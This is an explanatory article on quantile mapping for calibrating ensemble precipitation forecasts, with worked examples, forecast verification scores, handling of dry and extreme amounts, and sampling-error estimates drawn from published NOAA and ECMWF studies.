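# Quantile mapping and weighted quantile mapping for calibrating ensemble weather forecasts

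## Ensemble forecasts, their errors and the records used to correct them

Quantile mapping is a statistical method for correcting weather model output. It finds a forecast value's percentile among the model's past forecasts, then replaces the value with the one at the same percentile in the observed record. Weighted quantile mapping extends this to ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same time, by sorting the corrected forecasts from lowest to highest and giving them unequal probabilities. Both methods are forms of post-processing, the correction of model output using past forecasts and the weather that followed them. They are used mainly for precipitation, where a model's errors differ between places, between seasons, and between light and heavy rain.

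### Ensembles and their two faults

A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how that state will change. The estimate is never exact, and small errors in it can grow into large ones within days because the atmosphere is chaotic. Forecasting centres therefore run the model many times, with slightly different starting conditions or model physics, and look at how far the results diverge. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member.

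The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced its first ensemble forecasts in 1992, according to its *Fact sheet* on the subject. Its present ensemble has 50 members with altered starting conditions and physics, plus one unaltered control member. The runs have a grid spacing of about 9 km and extend to 15 days, according to the *Medium Range Ensemble* guide. ECMWF also runs a 50-member ensemble of its machine-learning model, described in *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*.

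The simplest way to get a probability from an ensemble is to count the members that forecast the event. If 17 of 51 members forecast at least 5 mm of rain at some place, the probability is 17/51, or one third. This method treats every member as equally likely, and any errors in the members carry over into the probability.

Ensemble forecasts can have a bias, an error that recurs in the same direction. *Statistical postprocessing of dual-resolution ensemble precipitation forecasts across Europe* (Gascón, Lavers and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier findings that global ensembles commonly overforecast light precipitation and underforecast heavy precipitation. Because the chance of rain is calculated by counting the members that forecast it, a small bias of this kind can cause a large error in probability. If every member has a trace of drizzle on a day that stays dry, the ensemble gives a 100%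 chance of rain. In a July 2016 case, the uncorrected five-day forecast put the chance of more than 0.1 mm of precipitation near 100% across most of central and northern Europe, and quantile mapping shrank that area.

The other fault is underdispersion, where the members lie too close together and the forecast is overconfident. In a well-spread ensemble of 51 members, the true value is equally likely to land in any of 52 slots (below the lowest member, between two neighbours, or above the highest), so it should fall outside their range in 2 cases out of 52, or about 4% of the time. In an underdispersed ensemble, it falls outside more often. Removing the bias does not fix this. If the members always lie within 2 mm of each other, and the true amount is 6 mm above them half the time and 6 mm below them the other half, the average error is zero. Shifting all the members up or down would reduce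 the error in one direction but increase it in the other.

### The record of past forecasts and outcomes

Correcting either fault takes a record of what the model predicted and what then occurred. Forecasters mostly take the outcome from an analysis, a gridded estimate of what the weather was. Gascón and colleagues took theirs from the European Flood Awareness System, which interpolates 24-hour rain-gauge totals onto a 5 km grid. *The U.S. National Blend of Models for Statistical Postprocessing* (Hamill, Engle and colleagues, 2017) used a product that adjusts an existing national precipitation analysis towards gauge-based ones. Forecasters treat the analysis as the truth in training and testing, but it has errors too, especially far from any gauge. Gascón and colleagues trained on every grid point but scored their forecasts only at the 2,400 points that correspond to weather stations, where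 they trusted the analysis more.

A training set consists of forecast-analysis pairs, each matching a forecast to the analysis for the same place and period. Each pair also has a lead time, the interval between the start of the forecast and the weather it predicts. The European "day 1" forecasts, for example, cover hours 6 to 30 after the start, because the analyses run from 06:00 UTC to 06:00 UTC the next day. Errors change with lead time, so a correction learned from one-day forecasts may not suit seven-day forecasts.

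Centres upgrade their models every year or so, which makes an archive of old forecasts less useful, because those forecasts contain the errors of retired versions. Centres therefore produce reforecasts, also called hindcasts, by running the current model for past dates. *Improving National Blend of Models Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts* (Hamill, Stovern and Smith, 2023) uses reforecasts from the American global ensemble. They cover 2000 to 2019 and start from reanalyses, which are retrospective analyses made with a data-assimilation system very close to the one in daily use. Reforecasts take a lot of computing, so they usually have fewer members than the live system. The American set has five members a day against 31 in real time, and the European set in the 2019 study had 11 against 51. This difference matters little for quantile mapping, but it complicates the weighting of members.

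Without reforecasts, a centre has to rely on recent forecasts. The 2017 American system used only the previous 60 days of data, partly because the weather service lacked storage for more. Its designers also worried that a longer window would include data from a season with different biases.

### Cumulative distributions and quantiles

Quantile mapping summarises the record with cumulative distribution functions, or CDFs. A climatological CDF gives the share of past values at or below a given amount, for one place, season and lead time:

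F(x) = (number of past values ≤ x) / (number of past values)

Ten past daily totals from the analysis at one grid point might be 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 14 mm. Seven of the ten are 3 mm or less, so F(3) = 0.7. The inverse function, F⁻¹(q), takes a cumulative probability q and returns the smallest amount x for which F(x) is at least q, so F⁻¹(0.7) = 3 mm and F⁻¹(0.9) = 8 mm. The amount that corresponds to a cumulative probability is called a quantile, so 8 mm is the 0.9 quantile, or 90th percentile, of this short record. Rain is awkward because many days can have the same total, zero. Here four days were dry, so F(0) = 0.4 and F⁻¹(q) = 0 mm for every q above 0 and up to 0.4.

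Suppose the model's forecasts for those ten days, also sorted, were 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9. They show both of the typical rain biases. The model had only two dry days, compared with four in the analysis, and its wettest forecast was 9 mm, compared with an analysed maximum of 14 mm. In the model's distribution, 1 mm has a cumulative probability of 0.4, which corresponds to 0 mm in the analysis, so quantile mapping would replace a forecast of 1 mm with 0 mm.

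The observed rainfall total that corresponds to a given forecast amount depends on the season. Hamill, Stovern and Smith compared 20 years of reforecasts with gauge readings from Ithaca, New York. In August, when showers and thunderstorms bring much of the rain, a 10 mm forecast has the same cumulative probability as an observed total of about 5 mm. In October, when steadier rain is more common, the matching total is about 8 mm. A correction trained on August and applied in October would remove too much rain, and Hamill and colleagues attribute the 60-day system's loss of skill between seasons to this kind of mismatch.

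### Measuring forecast quality

No single day can confirm or refute a 30% chance of rain, so the scores for probability forecasts average over many cases. The Brier score applies to a yes-or-no event, such as at least 5 mm in a day. It is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect set of forecasts scores 0, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25 whatever the weather does.

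Consider 100 days. On 60 of them the forecast chance of rain was 20%, and rain fell on 6. On the other 40 the forecast chance was 70%, and rain fell on 24. The Brier score works out at 0.16. That number means little until it has something to stand against, and the usual comparison is climatology, a forecast that gives the long-run frequency every time. Rain fell on 30 of the 100 days, so a constant 30% serves here, and it scores 0.21. The Brier skill score expresses the improvement as a fraction:

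BSS = 1 − BS / BS(climatology) = 1 − 0.16 / 0.21 ≈ 0.24

A skill score of 0.24 means the forecasts' error was 24% smaller than climatology's. A score of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means they were no better than climatology, and a negative score means they were worse.

Reliability is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. In this example, the event occurred for 10% of the 20% forecasts and 60% of the 70% forecasts, so both probabilities were ten percentage points too high. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against forecast probability, and these two forecasts would lie below the diagonal that marks perfect agreement.

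Resolution measures how much the observed frequency varies with the forecast probability. Rain was six times as frequent after a 70% forecast as after a 20% one, so these forecasts separated wetter days from drier ones. Climatology is perfectly reliable over this sample but has no resolution.

The Brier score splits into these two properties and a third term, uncertainty, which depends only on how often the event occurs:

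BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.16

The reliability term is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and how often the event occurred when that probability was forecast, so a smaller value means the forecasts are more reliable. The resolution term is the average squared difference between those observed frequencies and the overall frequency of 30%, and a larger value is better.

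Relabelling every 20% forecast as 10% and every 70% forecast as 60% reduces the reliability term to zero and the Brier score to 0.15. The resolution stays at 0.06 because the same days are still grouped together. Statistical correction often has a similar effect in practice. Gascón and colleagues found that post-processing improved reliability, while the gain in resolution was less clear.

When a skill score pools many places, a forecast system can appear skilful merely because deserts are drier than rainforests, which climatology already captures. Hamill and colleagues (2017) calculated climatology separately for each grid point and month. They still considered the conventional skill score suitable for comparing versions of a system but not for stating its absolute skill, and they had similar doubts about decomposing the Brier score over a mixed sample.

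The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does away with the choice of a threshold. It compares the whole forecast distribution with the observed value y:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

In this formula F is the CDF of today's ensemble, not of the climatological record, and H is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at y. Suppose four members have 0, 2, 4 and 10 mm and the analysis has 5 mm. The forecast CDF is 0.25 from 0 to 2 mm, 0.5 from 2 to 4 mm, and 0.75 from 4 to 10 mm. Multiplying each squared gap by the width of its interval gives

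(0.25² × 2) + (0.5² × 2) + (0.75² × 1) + (0.25² × 5) = 1.5 mm

A lower CRPS is better. For a single forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error, so this ensemble scored the same as a single forecast that missed by 1.5 mm. The CRPS is also the Brier score summed over every threshold, so a low score can hide poor performance at rare, heavy amounts.

### From river forecasts to a standard baseline

Quantile mapping reached ensemble weather forecasting largely through hydrology. A river model turns rainfall into streamflow and needs realistic rainfall amounts, which raw climate models do not supply. In *Long-range experimental hydrologic forecasting for the eastern United States*, Wood, Maurer and colleagues (2002) wanted to feed six-month climate forecasts into such a model. They reasoned that a biased forecast may still hold a useful signal when compared with the model's own climate. For each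 calendar month they had 210 hindcast values, ten for each year from 1979 to 1999, but only 21 observed values. They found each forecast's percentile among the hindcast values and took the observed rainfall or temperature at the same percentile. They tested the system on a drought and an El Niño winter and judged it successful, though only qualitatively.

Flood forecasting for Bangladesh applied the idea at shorter ranges. The Ganges and Brahmaputra enter the country from India, and Bangladesh had no flow data from upstream. *A 1-10-day ensemble forecasting scheme for the major river basins of Bangladesh* (Hopson and Webster, 2010) describes a system, in operation since 2003, that drives river models with ECMWF ensemble rainfall. Slides by Hopson, Webster and colleagues (2008), *Operational Flood Forecasting for Bangladesh using ECMWF ensemble weather forecasts*, show the effect of the rainfall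 correction. In 2004 the five-day forecasts for the Brahmaputra basin rose and fell with the observed rain but were far too wet. After the mapping, the observed rain lay within the range of the members. The slides also tally where the observations ranked among the members and describe the result as "better but not perfect!" The full system beat both climatology and persistence, the assumption that present conditions continue, at every lead time from one to ten days. That result does not test quantile mapping alone, because it also reflects the river models and a separate correction of their errors.

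In July 2017 the US National Weather Service began using quantile mapping operationally for precipitation in version 3.0 of its National Blend of Models, which combines several models into a starting point for its forecasters. The 2019 European study used quantile mapping with weights on the sorted ensemble members, following a procedure that Hamill and Michael Scheuerer had published for the United States a year earlier. A later version of the procedure for the American ensemble, trained on data from 2002 to 2019, produces experimental daily forecasts. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes them on its *GEFSv12 Quantile Mapping Data & Documentation* page.

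Because of this history, quantile mapping is a natural baseline that a new method must beat to justify its added complexity. Hamill and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that other statistical methods and machine learning might be more skilful than their own procedure, but they valued how easy it was to interpret and maintain. Comparing a new method only with the raw ensemble is too easy a test, because almost any sensible correction will remove some of the surplus drizzle. In the 100-day example, a neural network that cut the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15 would have done no better than relabelling two probabilities.

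## How quantile mapping corrects one forecast value

Quantile mapping rests on a single formula. Let f be today's forecast amount at a grid point, F_f the climatological CDF of the model's past forecasts there, and F_o the climatological CDF of the analyses. Then

corrected value = F_o⁻¹(F_f(f))

The inner part, F_f(f), is the forecast's cumulative probability in the model's record, and F_o⁻¹ finds the analysed amount with the same probability.

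### A worked example

Take one grid point, month and lead time, with ten past days on record. Sorted from driest to wettest, the amounts in millimetres are:

- Forecasts: 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20
- Analyses: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 9, 25

Today's forecast is 5 mm. Seven of the ten past forecasts were 5 mm or less, so F_f(5) = 0.7. In the analyses, the smallest amount with a cumulative probability of at least 0.7 is the seventh value, so the corrected forecast is 2 mm. The same look-up for the other amounts gives:

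| Forecast (mm) | Cumulative probability | Corrected forecast (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 25 |

The forecasts in this record average 5.1 mm, 1 mm more than the analysed average of 4.1 mm. Subtracting 1 mm from every forecast would remove the average error but leave the 5 mm forecast at 4 mm, twice the analysed amount at the same percentile. It would also lower the 20 mm forecast, which should be raised. Quantile mapping's correction depends on the forecast amount, so it can both remove drizzle and increase heavy rain.

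Mapping all ten past forecasts reproduces the list of analyses exactly. The general reason takes one line. If X is a forecast drawn at random from the model's climatology, then

P(F_o⁻¹(F_f(X)) ≤ x) = P(F_f(X) ≤ F_o(x)) = F_o(x)

The last step holds because a randomly drawn forecast has a 20% chance of being in the lowest 20% of the model's distribution, a 70% chance of being in the lowest 70%, and so on. The corrected forecasts therefore have the same CDF as the analyses. According to Gascón and colleagues, this result requires unlimited training data and live forecasts that behave like the reforecasts. The argument also assumes that amounts vary continuously, which is not true when many forecasts are exactly zero.

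Quantile mapping does not use information about which forecast preceded which outcome, because forecasters sort the two lists separately. The table would be the same whether the 20 mm forecast in the example came before the 25 mm day or before a dry one. The lists can even differ in length, as those that Wood and colleagues used did. Forecasters usually take both lists from the same period, so that an unusually wet year affects both CDFs. But even a model whose forecasts had no connection with the weather would get a plausible-looking mapping, which limits how far the method can calibrate a forecast.

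Hamill, Stovern and Smith built CDFs of six-hour rainfall at Ithaca from July, August and September data, for forecasts 18 to 24 hours ahead. The model's forecasts had fewer dry periods than the analyses, so their light and moderate amounts were too high. A forecast of 5 mm was at about the 91st percentile of the forecast distribution. The 91st percentile of the analyses was about 2.5 mm, so the mapping halved the forecast.

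### Repeating the correction for each member

Quantile mapping corrects each ensemble member separately, as *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts* (2022) specifies. Suppose five members forecast 1, 3, 5, 8 and 12 mm today. Using the table above, we correct these to 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9 mm. The number of members with at least 5 mm falls from three to one, so the forecast probability of at least 5 mm falls from 60% to 20%. If all the members share one forecast CDF, a member that was wetter than another can't become drier than it, because neither F_f nor F_o⁻¹ ever decreases, but the two can become equal, usually at zero.

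Whether members should share a CDF depends on how the centre builds its ensemble. The Canadian ensemble in the 2017 American system used different physics in different members, so one member could be consistently wetter than another. Hamill and colleagues (2017) therefore used a separate forecast CDF for each Canadian member and a single shared one for all the American members. Mapping with separate CDFs removes differences between members that come only from their biases. For example, 10 mm from a wet member and 7 mm from a dry one can lie at the same percentile of their respective CDFs and map to the same amount.

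Gascón and colleagues used a separate CDF for each of their 11 reforecast members during training. They found that adding the other members' data made little difference to skill and required considerably more computation. For the live ensemble, they applied the CDF of the reforecasts' control member to every member.

Forecasters can also map the ensemble mean, but the mean needs its own CDF. Averaging spreads rain over more days and flattens the peaks, so means tend to be too wet on light days and too dry on heavy ones. For its single-value rainfall forecasts, the 2017 system mapped the mean of the combined American and Canadian ensembles using a CDF of past means.

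### Three ways to estimate the distributions

The ten-day table is an empirical CDF because its probabilities come directly from the counts. The 2017 American system stored its CDFs this way, as a list of amounts and a matching list of cumulative probabilities. With so few values, the corrected amount changes in jumps. A 6 mm forecast has the same cumulative probability as a 5 mm forecast, 0.7, so it also becomes 2 mm. Linear interpolation smooths the jumps. Since 6 mm is a third of the way from 5 to 8 mm, its corrected value is a third of the way from 2 to 4 mm, or about 2.7 mm.

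Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta (2026) used this interpolated form over West Africa in *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG*. They corrected daily rainfall from neural networks and from ERA5, a global reanalysis, towards IMERG, a satellite-based rainfall estimate. For each grid point and month, they stored 100 quantiles of each distribution, at cumulative probabilities from 0 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, and interpolated between them.

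An empirical CDF makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it reproduces the sample's noise as well as its signal. *Robust bias-correction of precipitation extremes using a novel hybrid empirical quantile-mapping method* (2022) warns that the empirical method can be highly sensitive to the choice of training period and is prone to this kind of overfitting.

The usual alternative is to fit a smooth curve. Because rainfall has a spike at zero, the curve covers only the wet amounts:

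F(x) = z + (1 − z) G(x), for x > 0

Here z is the fraction of zeros and G is the CDF of the wet amounts alone. Forecasters commonly use a gamma distribution for G, which is a skewed distribution over positive amounts. Its shape parameter sets how strongly small amounts dominate, and its scale parameter stretches the curve along the rainfall axis. The whole CDF is then described by three numbers per grid point, which are z, the shape and the scale. Hamill and Scheuerer (2018), in *Probabilistic Precipitation Forecast Postprocessing Using Quantile Mapping and Rank-Weighted Best-Member Dressing*, point out that such CDFs take up very little disk space.

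The ten-day record shows how much the choice can matter. To keep the arithmetic short, fix the shape parameter at 1, which makes the gamma an exponential distribution with G(x) = 1 − e^(−x/m), where m is the mean wet amount. The forecasts have z = 0.3 and m = 7.3 mm, and the analyses have z = 0.5 and m = 8.2 mm. The calculation for a 5 mm forecast is:

1. Find its cumulative probability: 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − e^(−5/7.3)) ≈ 0.65.
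2. Convert that to a probability among the wet analyses: (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.30.
3. Find the wet amount with that probability: −8.2 × ln(1 − 0.30) ≈ 2.9 mm.

The empirical table gave 2 mm. Ten days are too few to tell which value is better, but the two would normally get closer as the record grew. Even with a long record, a gamma distribution that fits ordinary wet days may fit the heaviest ones poorly, because the fitted curve has to keep the gamma form.

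Hamill, Stovern and Smith replaced the gamma distribution with a more flexible curve wherever they had enough data. They worked with the cumulative hazard function,

H(x) = −ln(1 − G(x))

which spreads out the top of the distribution. Cumulative probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 crowd together near 1, but their hazard values are 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9. For an exponential distribution H is simply x/m, a straight line, and for real rainfall it is usually much closer to a line than the CDF is. That makes it easier to fit accurately.

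The fitting starts by sorting the wet amounts and giving each the probability (i − 0.5)/n, where i is its position in the list and n is the number of wet amounts. This rule, the Hazen plotting position, keeps the largest amount's probability below 1, where the hazard would be infinite. The five wet analyses in the example (1, 2, 4, 9 and 25 mm) get probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and hazard values of 0.11, 0.36, 0.69, 1.20 and 2.30.

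The method then fits a cubic spline to the points, which is a series of short cubic curves joined smoothly at knots. More knots let the spline follow the data more closely, including the noise, so the number of knots depends on the number of wet values. Forecasts get one knot per 30 wet values, up to nine, so 150 wet values give five knots. Analyses follow the same rule, with a minimum of three. The knots are closer together at high amounts, where the corrections can be large. With eight knots, the lowest is near the 53rd percentile of wet amounts and the highest is near the 97th.

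The forecast spline converts an amount to a hazard value, and the analysis spline converts a hazard value to an amount. The mapping formula needs only these two conversions, so the live system never has to invert a curve. It reads stored spline coefficients instead of loading two decades of data every day.

Hamill and colleagues fitted the spline only when they had at least 100 wet forecast values and 50 wet analyses. The forecast minimum is higher because five reforecast members contribute to each day. With fewer wet values than that, but more than ten, they fitted a gamma distribution instead, and with ten or fewer they left the forecast uncorrected. They describe the limit of 100 as somewhat arbitrary. To check the fit at Ithaca, they repeated it 18 times, leaving out a different year each time. The forecast CDFs barely changed, which suggests that the spline was not simply fitting noise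 from particular years.

How these choices affect forecast skill is less clear. Gudmundsson, Bremnes and colleagues (2012), in *Downscaling RCM precipitation to the station scale using statistical transformations*, compared three kinds of method at 82 Norwegian rainfall stations: those that assume a theoretical distribution, those that fit a simple equation linking modelled to observed amounts, and nonparametric methods, which assume neither. The nonparametric methods reduced bias the most. But the data came from a regional climate model, which does not try to predict the weather on particular dates, so the results show which methods match a distribution well, but not which give the best forecasts.

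Gascón and colleagues call their CDFs "empirical", although they estimated them with a fraction of zeros and a fitted gamma distribution. Two systems with that label may therefore correct heavy rain quite differently.

### Dry forecasts

When the model produces too much light rain, the formula turns the excess into zeros, as in the worked example. NOAA's *quantile_map_x25_gamma2*, a Fortran routine for the gamma version of the method, explicitly sets the corrected amount to zero if the forecast's cumulative probability is at or below the fraction of zeros in the analysis.

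A forecast of zero has no single percentile. Three of the ten past forecasts were dry, so a dry forecast today could fall at any percentile from 0 to 30. In this record, the choice of percentile doesn't affect the corrected value, because the analyses are also dry at all of those percentiles.

Suppose the model were dry too often. If the two lists were swapped, five of the ten forecasts would be dry but only three of the ten analyses. The formula would give a dry forecast a cumulative probability of 0.5, where the analysed amount would be 2 mm, so every dry forecast would become a forecast of 2 mm.

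Gascón and colleagues avoided this with what they call an ad hoc rule, which leaves a forecast of zero at zero. NOAA's routine does the same. The rule is safe, but it cannot correct a model that forecasts too many dry days. In the swapped example, half the corrected forecasts would still be dry, compared with 30% of the analyses.

Another option is to rank the dry forecasts at random. The system draws a percentile between 0 and 50 for each dry forecast and maps that percentile. On average, three of the five dry forecasts would stay dry, one would become 1 mm and one would become 2 mm. This restores the right number of dry days, but which days get the rain is random. Sagna and colleagues ranked dry days this way in one of their comparison methods, which derives from the procedure Wood and colleagues used for river forecasting. Models more often produce too much drizzle than too little, so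 the simpler rule does little harm for most forecasts.

### Amounts near and beyond the top of the record

The ten-day record contains no forecast above 20 mm. If the model now predicts 30 mm, F_f(30) = 1, and the formula gives the largest analysed amount, 25 mm. A forecast of 60 mm would also be capped at 25 mm, because the formula can only return analysed amounts from the record.

To avoid the cap, a forecaster can add to the capped value the amount by which the forecast exceeds the highest past forecast. Here that amount is 10 mm, so the corrected value is 25 + 10 = 35 mm. This is the same as applying the correction at the top of the record, +5 mm, to every higher forecast. Applying the ratio instead (25/20 = 1.25) gives 37.5 mm. With the capped value of 25 mm, that makes three possible answers, and there is no basis in the ten days of data for choosing among them.

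Even within the range of the record, a small error in probability can cause a large error in the corrected amount, because the CDF is almost flat near the top. In the example, with interpolation, an error of 0.05 in cumulative probability changes the corrected value by 0.5 mm between the sixth and seventh analyses, but by 8 mm between the ninth and tenth.

Operational systems therefore stop using the plain formula at some high percentile. Hamill, Stovern and Smith stop at q, the 99th percentile of the wet forecast amounts:

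corrected value = F_o⁻¹(F_f(q)) + (f − q), for f > q

If q is 40 mm and maps to 50 mm, a forecast of 55 mm becomes 50 + 15 = 65 mm. The 99th percentile here is that of wet amounts only. Where 70% of forecasts are dry, its cumulative probability in the full distribution is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.997, so the rule affects about three forecasts in a thousand.

Earlier versions had only 60 days of training data and stopped using the plain formula at a lower percentile. The 2017 system switched to a fitted straight line above the 95th percentile, and the 2018 version above the 90th. In NOAA's routine, the line relates the forecast quantiles from the 91st to the 99th percentile to the analysed quantiles at the same percentiles. Above the 99th percentile, the routine adds the amount by which the forecast exceeds that percentile. Although this step is labelled a regression, it fits the line to sorted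 quantiles, so it still doesn't use which forecast went with which outcome.

Sagna and colleagues tested the alternatives on ERA5 rainfall. They trained the mapping on the 2019 rainy season and applied it to 2020, then did the reverse. The mappings below used the plain formula up to the 99th percentile. The error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference from the satellite estimate. The last column divides the 99th percentile of the corrected rainfall by that of the satellite estimate, so 1 is ideal.

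| Treatment above the 99th percentile | Error (mm per day) | Ratio of 99th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio | 17.5 | 1.39 |
| Constant difference (adding the excess) | 12.9 | 1.18 |
| Cap | 11.7 | 1.03 |

The cap did best on both measures, and the constant ratio did far worse than the others. The cap and the constant difference performed almost equally well at detecting days with at least 40 mm. Uncorrected ERA5 rainfall had a smaller error (10.7 mm) than any of these methods, but its 99th percentile was only 0.81 times the satellite value.

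This is evidence against adding the excess after a short training period, but it is less relevant to the American system. Each mapping in the test used one season of data, with roughly 750 values per month from 25 neighbouring grid points. Its 99th percentile depended on seven or eight of those values, probably from a few storms. Hamill, Stovern and Smith had 18 years of data, so they could estimate the correction at the 99th percentile much better before extending it to higher values.

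Capping can make extreme rainfall too rare in the corrected forecasts. When Sagna and colleagues applied their chosen design to four later seasons, days above 100 mm were only 66% to 88% as frequent in the corrected rainfall as in the satellite estimate, depending on the model. Capping also rules out record rainfall, so a flood forecaster may prefer to extrapolate, even though the result is uncertain.

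### Finer detail from a finer analysis

The forecast and the analysis can have different grid spacings. The American ensemble supplies rainfall on a 0.25° grid (about 25 km), while the analyses in the 2023 system have a spacing of about 3 km, so dozens of analysis points lie within one model grid box. Hamill, Stovern and Smith interpolate the forecast to the fine grid and map it at each point using that point's own analysed CDF.

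Suppose a valley and a nearby ridge lie in the same grid box and both have a forecast at the 80th percentile. If the 80th percentile of the analyses is 4 mm in the valley and 9 mm on the ridge, the mapping produces those two amounts from nearly the same forecast. Adding fine detail to a coarse forecast is called downscaling. Quantile mapping does this implicitly, with no extra step, because the detail comes from the chosen analysis.

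Hamill and colleagues (2017) compared reforecasts with analyses over 14 winters at two points in southern Oregon, one degree of longitude apart. A daily forecast of 15 mm corresponded to about 23 mm in the analysis at the western point and about 10 mm at the eastern point. They suggest that the model's smoothed terrain was partly responsible for the difference. A single correction for the whole region would have made the forecast worse at one of the two points.

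The detail that the mapping adds reflects what is usual at each place. In March 2019, a band of very moist air from the Pacific reached southern California, and the mapping raised the forecast probability of heavy rain along the coast east of Santa Barbara, where the terrain often strengthens rainfall. It did not improve the forecast of the precipitation maxima over the southern Sierra Nevada. The correction does not depend on wind direction or atmospheric stability, so a ridge gets the same adjustment whichever way the wind blows.

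Quantile mapping also cannot create individual showers that the forecast lacks. The neural networks in Sagna and colleagues' West African study produced smooth rain fields. At wavelengths of about 100 km, the main network's rainfall had less than 0.2% of the variance in the satellite estimate, and quantile mapping raised this to only 4%. The mapping changed the amounts inside each rain area but barely changed the area's shape.

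## How much past data the mapping needs

The ten-day records in the examples above are far too short for real use. A working system needs enough past forecasts and analyses to estimate two CDFs at every grid point. The heaviest amounts determine how much data is needed, because few of them occur in any record and the mapping is most sensitive to error for them.

### Sampling error at high percentiles

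An empirical CDF is a set of averages. For a fixed amount x, each past day counts as 1 if its total was x or less and as 0 if it was more, and F(x) is the mean of those ones and zeros. If the n days are independent and the true cumulative probability is p, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is

SE(p) = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 60 days of past data, the standard error of the estimated chance of exceeding a value is 0.065 at the median and 0.013 at the 99th percentile. The error is about an eighth of the chance of exceeding the median, but it is larger than the 0.01 chance of exceeding the 99th percentile.

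The mapping returns an amount, so the error in probability has to be converted to millimetres. Dividing it by the slope of the CDF, which is nearly flat at the top, does this approximately. Take a point where 70% of days are dry and the wet amounts follow an exponential distribution with a mean m of 8 mm. The slope of the CDF is then (1 − p)/m, and

SE(x) ≈ m √(p / ((1 − p) n))

The true 90th percentile at this point is 8.8 mm and the true 99th is 27.2 mm. Estimates from a 60-day record have standard errors of about 3 mm for the 90th percentile and 10 mm for the 99th.

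The table shows the results of these formulas for three designs. The 2017 American system used a 60-day window, and the table leaves out its extra locations. Gascón and colleagues used nine reforecast dates in each of 20 years and pooled data from 50 places. Hamill, Stovern and Smith used three months from each of 18 years. This gives about 1,650 analyses and, with five members a day, about 8,250 forecasts.

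| Training data | Number of values | SE of probability at 99th percentile | SE of amount at 99th percentile (mm) | Expected values above 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, one point | 60 | 0.013 | 10.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 years × 9 dates, one point | 180 | 0.0074 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| 20 years × 9 dates × 50 places | 9,000 | 0.0010 | 0.8 | 90 |
| 18 years × 3 months, analyses | 1,650 | 0.0024 | 2.0 | 16.5 |
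| 18 years × 3 months × 5 members, forecasts | 8,250 | 0.0011 | 0.9 | 82.5 |

A 60-day record has a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of containing no value above the true 99th percentile, so the 10.3 mm in the first row is only a rough guide. For the 180-value record, the chance is still 16%. Halving the error takes four times as many values.

Dry places need longer records because dry days help to estimate the fraction of zeros but not the distribution of wet amounts. Where rain falls on one day in twenty, 60 days contain about three wet amounts and 1,650 days contain about 83. Fitting a gamma distribution or a spline reduces the noise because moderate amounts then help to determine the top of the curve, but it also makes the result depend more on the chosen form.

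Quantile mapping uses two estimated curves, and both contribute error. If the errors are independent, the 18-year design has a combined standard error at the 99th percentile of √(0.0024² + 0.0011²) ≈ 0.0027. With one reforecast member instead of five, it would be 0.0035. With unlimited members it would still be 0.0024, because extra members don't improve the estimate of the analysed CDF. This may partly explain why Gascón and colleagues gained little skill by adding members to their forecast CDFs.

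A forecast that doesn't use extreme percentiles needs fewer past values. *QuantWeather* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) forecasts which fifth of the climatological distribution the weekly rainfall will fall in, two to six weeks ahead. It estimates the observed 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles from 100 values for each place and date. The formula gives a standard error of 0.04 at the 80th percentile, which is a fifth of the 0.2 chance of exceeding that percentile. For estimating the 99th percentile, 100 values would be little better than 60.

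### Why the effective sample is smaller

These figures assume that every value is independent, which is rarely true of weather data. Members of one ensemble predict the same storm, a wet spell can last several days, and one weather system can bring rain to many grid points. Suppose a group has k values and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. For estimating an average, the group is worth only

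k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent values. The correlation that matters here is between the ones and zeros that record whether each value exceeded the amount in question.

At short lead times, the members are still close together. If ρ is 0.8, five members are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasts, and the 8,250 forecasts in the table are equivalent to about 2,000. The members spread out at longer lead times. If ρ falls to 0.3, five members are equivalent to 2.3 independent forecasts, and the 8,250 are equivalent to about 3,750.

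Magnusson's lecture slides, *Estimation of the model climate (reforecasts)*, give an example from an older ECMWF design with 500 values, drawn from five members, five start dates and 20 years. The 99th percentile of the strongest daily wind gust was 30–35 m/s in one-day forecasts but 21–25 m/s in seven-day forecasts. The slides also show forecasts made 12 and 180 hours ahead for 26 December 1999, a day of severe storms in western Europe. If all five members predict the same storm, they make up the entire top 1% of the 500 values. Members are less likely to agree on such a storm a week ahead, so the estimated percentile can drop even if the model's climate is unchanged.

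If the correlation between consecutive days is r and decays geometrically at longer gaps, the effective sample size is the number of days multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 + r). With r = 0.2, the 1,650 analyses are equivalent to 1,100 independent days. Values four days apart would be almost independent, so running a reforecast only every fourth day would cut the computing by 75% but the effective sample by only about 63%. With a fixed budget, a forecasting centre can therefore get more information from widely spaced start dates over many years than from daily starts over a few.

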